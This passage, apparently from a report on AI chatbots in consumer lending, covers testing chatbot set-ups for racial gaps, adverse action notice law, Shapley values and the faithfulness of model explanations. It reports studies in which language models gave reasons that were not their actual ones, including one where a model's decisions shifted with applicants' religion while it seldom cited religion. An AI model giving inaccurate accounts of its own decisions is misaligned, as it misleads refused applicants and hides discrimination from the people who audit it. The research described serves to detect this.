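Most lenders can't retrain the language model behind their chatbot, but they can change its instructions, what it sees, and what it must include in an answer. These are the main candidates:

| Change | What it might fix | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | A harmful instruction, such as telling everyone below 640 to build credit first | The model may follow the new wording unevenly |
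| Different model | Habits of advice learned in training | The new model may treat another group worse |
| Removing names | Different answers to "Emily" and "Lakisha" | Jobs, addresses and dialect still reveal group membership |
| Rewriting messages in one style | Reactions to dialect, spelling or tone | The rewrite may lose facts or signs of distress |
| Fixed eligibility rules | Wrong guesses about who qualifies | The rules themselves may exclude one group more often |
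| Required list of options | Cheaper loans left out of the answer | A long list may hide the best choice |

One simple alternative is to instruct the model to "use no bias", but a gap in interest rates remained when researchers tried this on GPT-4 Turbo. A lender that runs an open model could also try control vectors, as long as it applied the same one to every customer. Rewriting messages needs particular care because it reversed one system's small gaps in the test on complaints.

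With fixed eligibility rules, ordinary software compares the Houston borrower's credit score, income and deposit with each loan's requirements, and the language model explains the result. This should prevent the inconsistent minimum scores that testers heard at BancorpSouth. The system could then be required to list the three cheapest loans she qualifies for, whatever she asked for.

A lender can combine these changes, so even a few options for each produce dozens of set-ups. The changes apply to every customer alike, which makes them easier to defend against a claim of disparate treatment.

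### Deciding what counts as equally good advice

A lender can check a credit model's predictions against later outcomes, but it has to decide for itself what counts as a good answer from a chatbot. If it measures quality by revenue, steering people into expensive cards will look like an improvement. The lender can defend revenue as a legitimate business need only up to a point. Black and colleagues point out that in cases against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies, the CFPB proposed alternative pricing policies that would have reduced the lenders' interest income. Scoring the advice by whether it is right for the borrower, and reporting revenue separately, keeps revenue from being counted as quality.

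The test cases can follow the design proposed for a paired test of credit advice, with real questions, a list of real loans and their requirements, and each borrower's full finances. A reply fails if it tells the borrower to wait when she could get a suitable loan, or to apply when every lender on the list would refuse her. It also fails if it gets a cost wrong or recommends a loan that is clearly worse than another on the list. If her message omits a fact that decides the answer, a good reply asks for it. The quality score is the percentage of replies that pass.

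The lender should also keep separate counts of borrowers encouraged to apply when they are certain to be refused and borrowers wrongly discouraged from applying, just as Gillis and colleagues cap two error rates. In a combined count, a fall in the second error could hide a large rise in the first. Scorers should not know which set-up produced a reply or which group the borrower belongs to, and the lender should report quality for each group.

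### Five set-ups compared

Suppose a mortgage lender collects questions from 1,000 Black and 1,000 white borrowers and sends them all to five versions of its chatbot. The gap is the percentage of white borrowers whom the chatbot tells to apply minus the percentage of Black borrowers. Before starting, the lender decides to choose the version with the smallest gap, as long as its quality score is no more than 3 points below the current version's. It then repeats the test with questions from 2,000 new people. All the figures are invented, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals:

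| Set-up | Quality, first test | Gap, first test | Quality, fresh cases | Gap, fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 80 ± 2 | 14 ± 4 | 80 ± 2 | 13 ± 4 |
| Names removed | 80 ± 2 | 12 ± 4 | 80 ± 2 | 13 ± 4 |
| Messages rewritten in one style | 78 ± 2 | 7 ± 4 | 76 ± 2 | 10 ± 4 |
| Different model, current prompt | 84 ± 2 | 15 ± 4 | 83 ± 2 | 14 ± 4 |
| Eligibility rules and required list | 80 ± 2 | 5 ± 4 | 79 ± 2 | 7 ± 4 |

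The first test selects the eligibility rules with the required list. On fresh cases, the gap grows from 5 points to 7. This is normal because the smallest of several measured gaps is usually small partly by luck. If five set-ups had the same true gap and independent measurements with a standard error of 2 points, the smallest measured gap would be 2.3 points too low on average, and with 100 set-ups it would be about 5 points too low. Sending the same questions to every set-up reduces this effect, but a lender that tries dozens of prompts still needs fresh cases.

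Removing names seemed to help slightly in the first test, but the improvement disappeared. Rewriting messages met the quality standard at first but failed it on fresh cases, scoring 4 points below the current version.

The margins in the table are too wide to judge whether the chosen set-up is good enough. Because both versions answered the same questions, the lender can compare them case by case, as in a matched-pair test. Suppose that, on the fresh cases, 165 questions got a good answer only from the current version and 145 only from the new one. The new version is then 1 point worse, plus or minus 1.7 points. Even the bottom of that range, 2.7 points worse, is within the limit of 3.

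The lender can check the gap in the same way. Suppose the new set-up raises the share of people told to apply from 70% to 71% for white borrowers and from 57% to 64% for Black borrowers, so the gap falls by 6 points. If the new set-up changed the answer for 150 white and 170 Black borrowers, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The share told to apply doesn't drop for either group, and judging by the quality score, the extra encouragement is mostly sound.

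The different model gives the best advice, so the lender may want to adopt it despite its 14-point gap. The old model with the eligibility rules would then be 4 points worse than the new standard and no longer count as equally good. An obvious next candidate is the different model with the eligibility rules and the required list, but the lender would have to test that combination on another set of fresh cases.

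The lender also has to check other protected groups. People interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that lenders often tested only for race and sex, and that it is hard to reduce disparities for every group at once. For example, a required list that closes the racial gap might confuse older borrowers. An update to the language model could also leave the lender, like Upstart's monitor, with an alternative to a model no longer in use.

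## Explaining a denial to the person refused

US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Accurate reasons can help applicants correct an error, improve their chances next time or notice discrimination. A language model can make the explanation easier to read, but it can also make a wrong reason sound convincing.

### What the notice must contain

Suppose the lender denies the Houston borrower's mortgage application. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send her an adverse action notice. The notice can omit the reasons and tell her that she may ask for them, an option the Federal Reserve Board (2011) described when it revised its sample forms. In that case, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to reply.

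Regulation B requires a lender to give the "principal" reasons for a denial. It sets no fixed number, but the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, even if they seem odd. If the lender refused a loan because of the age of a car, the notice has to list "age of automobile". The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out.

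If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to name the credit bureau and tell the borrower that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The lender must disclose the credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit checks. These factors explain only the score. For example, high card balances might have pulled her score down to 660, while the lender refused her because of her monthly debt payments. Listing the factors behind the score therefore does not satisfy Regulation B.

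### Whether the CFPB's circulars still stand

The CFPB said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a model's complexity does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons under these rules, and federal regulators later said the same in their joint statement. A summary on JD Supra noted that buying the model from a supplier is no excuse either. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders not to choose just the closest reason on the sample form. For example, if a model refused someone because of her profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be specific enough.

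The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The rules they interpreted remain in force, and the CFPB's summary of the April 2026 rule that ended the effects test lists no change to adverse action notices. A borrower can still argue that a vague or invented reason violates Regulation B, but she can't present the circulars as the Bureau's current view, and the remaining commentary was written with simple scorecards in mind.

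### Points lost on a scorecard

Suppose the lender uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 200, and the Houston borrower gets 185 points (all the figures in this example are invented):

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| Debt payments | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Savings | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 32 | 35 |
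| Total | 185 | 202 | 230 |

Two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully give the refused applicant different reasons, because the commentary allows a lender to pick the factors on which she falls furthest below either applicants who just passed or all applicants. Compared with those who just passed, she is 20 points behind on debt payments, 10 on savings and 5 on credit history, so a lender that gives two reasons would name debt payments and savings. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points behind on credit history, 20 on debt payments and 15 on savings, so the lender would name credit history and debt payments.

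### Shapley values

On a scorecard, each factor adds its points regardless of the others. In a machine learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on the rest, so a lender can't read off how many points each factor cost the applicant. Many lenders use Shapley values instead, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group.

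The method starts from the model's average prediction and adds the applicant's facts one at a time. The Shapley value of a fact is the average change it makes over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum covers every set S of factors that excludes factor i. v(S) is the model's average prediction when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from other applicants. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

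Suppose a model uses only credit history and debt payments, and predicts an average default risk of 10%. Given only a borrower's credit history, it predicts 14%. Given only her debt payments, it predicts 12%, and given both, it predicts 22%. If credit history comes first, it adds 4 percentage points and debt payments add 8. If debt payments come first, they add 2 and credit history adds 10. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 7 points for credit history and 5 for debt payments, and they add up to the 12-point difference between the borrower's predicted risk and the average.

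On the scorecard, the order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are her points on each factor minus the average for all applicants. Credit history is the main reason, at −25. If the lender instead compared her with applicants who just passed, the main reason would be debt payments again. The lender still has to choose whom to compare her with, even though Shapley values are often presented as the objective solution.

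With 20 factors there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so software such as SHAP estimates the values from a sample. Other software can rank the factors differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP with a rival method, LIME, on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods largely agreed on which ten factors mattered most, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.43, which could be due to chance.

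### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A lender can also look for the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. The borrower needs 15 more points for approval. Suppose she could get them by saving another $1,000, raising her credit score by 20 points, or cutting her debt payments by $150 a month.

An applicant might be refused a loan that she would have got with $1,000 more in savings, a credit score 20 points higher or monthly debt payments $150 lower. A common way to compare these changes is to divide each by the factor's full range. If savings run from $0 to $100,000, credit scores from 300 to 850 and monthly debt payments from $0 to $3,000, the changes are 1%, 3.6% and 5% of the range, so the change in savings is the smallest. But if she needs ten months to save $1,000 and her $150-a-month car loan ends in three, the quickest way for her to be approved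 is to finish paying off the car loan.

The main reason for the same refusal now depends on the method:

| Method | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Points lost compared with applicants who just passed | Debt payments |
| Shapley values, with all applicants as the comparison group | Credit history |
| Smallest change relative to each factor's range | Savings |

None of these is wrong. The smallest change is the most useful to someone who wants to reapply, but a notice that named only savings would be legally risky, because debt payments took more points off her score than savings did on either comparison, and under the commentary a lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender could list the principal reasons and add the smallest change as advice.

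### Putting computed reasons into words

Few applicants could use a Shapley value of +0.135. A language model can turn it into an explanation that a 48-month loan is much longer than the 18 months typical of approved applicants, as in an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026). People seem to like such explanations. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred mortgage explanations from a specially trained model to those from a model without that training. They also rated them higher for clarity and trust, though people may trust a clear explanation even when it is false.

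Pratama and Tseng gave Phi-2, a small language model, the four main factors behind a credit decision and told it whether each had raised or lowered the risk. In one case they audited, the model described three factors as increasing the risk when they had reduced it. Phi-2 is far weaker than current models, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens. Still, the prompt had followed the usual precautions. The researchers recommend checking the finished text against the list of factors, which is easy to automate.

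Van den Bulck and colleagues ran a larger test with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models explained unfavourable decisions about 400 people, 100 of whom were loan applicants from 1970s Germany. Each prompt disclosed the person's protected characteristics, left them out, or swapped one for another. The quality of the explanations differed between groups in two ways:

- **False statements.** Some facts about applicants tended to trigger plausible errors, and those facts were more common in some groups. A more accurate model removed this difference.
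- **Detail and tone.** When the prompt disclosed a characteristic such as sex, the models gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Leaving the characteristic out mostly solved this.

A lender can follow both lessons easily. The language model doesn't need the applicant's name to write the letter, because ordinary software can add it afterwards. The lender can then compare error rates across groups, as it would for any other outcome.

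### A model's own account of its decision

The problem is harder if the language model made the decision itself, because no separate list of reasons exists. Asking the model why it refused someone produces more text based on the same file, not a record of how it decided. Under the commentary, reasons for a scoring system's decision must come from the factors it scored, and reasons for a human decision must come from what the person reviewed. A language model that reads a whole file fits neither category neatly, but both require the stated reasons to be the actual reasons for the decision.

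*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that language models are better at putting computed credit reasons into words than at working out which factors mattered. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared four small open models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their SHAP values. In a loan repayment task where the models also had to explain their answers, they correctly described the direction of effect for 25% to 67% of factors, while guessing would get a third right. In a companion study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemma 2 described high debt relative to income as bad for repayment, but its SHAP values suggested that high debt raised its estimate of the chance of repayment.

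These results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers asked the models what effect each factor would generally have, not why they had refused a particular applicant, so the models may have been describing lending in general. The models are also all from 2024.

Models have also struggled to identify the smallest change that would reverse their decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. When asked for any change that would reverse a prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked how a house could be worth over $1.5 million, for example, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to suggest changes that were too small.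 In the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. A refused borrower who got such an answer might save a little more, reapply and be refused again. Newer models may do better, but in this study the more capable models had no clear advantage.

### Testing a stated reason

A lender can test an explanation by changing the stated reason and running the decision again. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test on eight set-ups of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, though not for credit decisions. Each model chose a financial adviser for 100 invented clients and named the three client facts that had influenced it most. The researchers then changed one fact at a time. In 58% of cases, a fact the model had not named affected its choice more than at least one of the three it had named.

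That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it compares the strongest of 15 unnamed facts with the weakest of three named ones, and the researchers ran each change only three times. Across all the clients, the facts that models named most often tended to be the ones that mattered most, so the explanations were informative, but they were unreliable for any single client.

A lender could test the model's explanations by taking 200 refusals in which debt payments were listed as the main reason. It lowers each applicant's debt payments to a level typical of approved applicants and adjusts any totals that depend on them, leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose 110 refusals become approvals, compared with 6 when the lender reruns the original files and 14 when it instead changes a fact not mentioned in the explanation. Debt payments clearly affect the decisions, but 90 applicants are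 still refused even with lower payments.

For those 90, either the stated reason is false or another reason was enough by itself to refuse them. The lender can tell which by changing all the stated reasons at once. If most of the 90 then get approved, the stated reasons were the right ones. If not, an unstated reason is blocking approval.

A lender could also keep only the stated reasons, hide the other facts and see whether the model still refuses. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that tests that remove the stated reasons and tests that keep only those can differ on which of two explanations is more accurate. A lender should therefore choose its test before seeing the results. A test that changes the stated reasons is more relevant to a borrower who wants to know what to fix.

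### True reasons that don't help

A denial letter can give a true reason and still mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family refused public housing because it has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A model's explanation mentions only the assets, so the family could reduce them, reapply and be refused again.

Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models for refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food aid and student grants. When a refusal had several reasons, the leading commercial models named enough of them for the person to be able to reverse it in 92% to 99% of cases. Small open models did so in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. The weaker models did much better when told to list every rule that applied.

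Lenders have similar fixed rules, such as a minimum credit score, a maximum debt ratio and a minimum deposit. A notice that stops at four reasons, as the commentary advises, could omit a fifth that also disqualifies the borrower. The commentary does not forbid a longer list, and a lender could at least warn her that other reasons apply.

Reviewers also need to ask whether acting on an explanation would get the person approved. Arunkumar found that language models asked whether the reasons in an explanation were correct accepted nearly every explanation, including those that would leave the person refused even if they followed them. When the question was whether acting on the explanation would work, the best of the three models identified the useful explanations almost perfectly.

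### When a chat becomes an application

A lender owes an adverse action notice only to someone who has applied, but a person can apply without filling in a form. According to the commentary, a conversation counts as an inquiry or an application depending on how the lender responds, regardless of whether the customer uses the word "apply". A lender may evaluate a customer's details, tell her what loan she could get and explain how to apply, and still treat the conversation as an inquiry. But if it evaluates her details, decides that it won't approve her and tells her so, it has refused an application.

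Suppose the Houston borrower tells a lender's chatbot her income, debts, savings and credit score, and asks whether she could borrow $220,000. The consequences depend on the reply:

| Chatbot's reply | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "We usually require a score of at least 640" | Inquiry, because it only describes a general policy |
| "You could borrow about $190,000, and here is how to apply" | Inquiry, if the lender presents it as information about what she could get |
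| "You would not qualify" | Refused application, so the lender owes her a notice |
| "I'd wait a year and pay down your card first" | Unclear, because it may or may not amount to a refusal |

In one of the commentary's examples, a creditor tells a customer that it "would not approve" a mortgage because of a bankruptcy, and this counts as a denial. The example undermines any argument by the lender that "you would not qualify" is only a prediction by software with no authority to decide. A disclaimer that only a loan officer can make decisions might help the lender, but probably not if the chatbot had assessed the customer's details and clearly told her no. The advice to wait a year is harder to classify, and a court might ask whether a reasonable customer would think the lender had turned her down.

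If the chatbot's reply is a refusal, the lender has to send the applicant written notice that either gives its reasons or says she can ask for them. The lender may not know who she is. Under the Regulation B commentary, a lender that takes an application by telephone must ask for the caller's name and address, and has no further duty to notify a caller who declines to give them. The same approach would suit an anonymous chat, which the commentary doesn't mention. The lender also owes her the FCRA disclosures if it looked up her credit report, but probably not if it relied only on what she typed.

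If a chatbot refused a borrower, that would also strengthen the borrower's claim to be an applicant, whom ECOA protects against disparate treatment. Lenders therefore have a reason to instruct their chatbots never to refuse anyone. Customers would then hear about general policies and have to guess whether they meet them.

If a general assistant, rather than a lender, tells a person she doesn't qualify for a loan, nobody owes her a denial notice. The assistant's operator is not normally a creditor, and no lender has refused her. She can ask the assistant for its reasons, but it can only describe what lenders tend to want.

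### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, with some exceptions. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to credit scores in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). A German bank had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the rules then apply to the credit agency even though the bank takes the last step.

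In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a formula would not. Such an explanation is close to the smallest-change method. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests, rather than refuse outright.

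The US duty applies whether a person or a machine refused the loan. The European right covers more of the process, but it generally applies only to automated decisions, and the applicant has to request the explanation. For high-risk systems such as credit scoring, the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, as Van den Bulck and colleagues note.

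A European bank's chatbot that assesses a customer and rejects her without human involvement could well be making an automated decision under the GDPR. A general assistant's "you would not qualify" probably isn't one, because no lender relies on it and only the borrower might rely heavily on it.

### What stated reasons reveal about discrimination

One purpose of the ECOA notice is to protect applicants from discrimination, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. This protection works best when the stated reason is false. For example, if a letter cites unverified income and the applicant has proof that the lender verified it, she has grounds to ask for the real reason. Having to give a written reason may also discourage lenders from refusing people on a whim, although Citibank's staff made up reasons to hide their use of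 surnames in credit decisions.

A true reason can hide discrimination much more effectively than a false one. Suppose a lender refuses Black applicants whose debt payments exceed 43% of income but allows white applicants up to 47%. A Black applicant at 45% gets a letter that accurately cites her debts as the reason for the denial. She has no way of knowing that a white applicant with the same ratio got the loan.

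*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about religion. It refused one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. The paper reports that when religion changed the decision, the model cited it as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

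Changing the stated reason may not expose this bias. If the refused applicant had lower debts, the model might well approve the loan, and the explanation would pass the test. The debts did affect the decision, but the model gave them more weight for applicants of some religions than for others. To detect this, a tester has to keep the debts the same and change the religion, as in a matched-pair test.

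Proxies are hard to spot from a denial letter. An applicant who reads that her college counted against her may not know that this factor excludes more Black applicants than white ones, and the lender doesn't have to explain why it uses it.

Denial reasons are more informative when compared across many applicants. If a lender cites unverifiable income in 24% of refusals to Hispanic applicants and 11% of refusals to white applicants, an examiner knows to look at how the lender checks income. Most US mortgage lenders must report their reasons for refusals, so outside researchers can make this comparison for home loans. They will not be able to do this for small-business loans using the new federal data, because the CFPB dropped denial reasons from those reports in May 2026.
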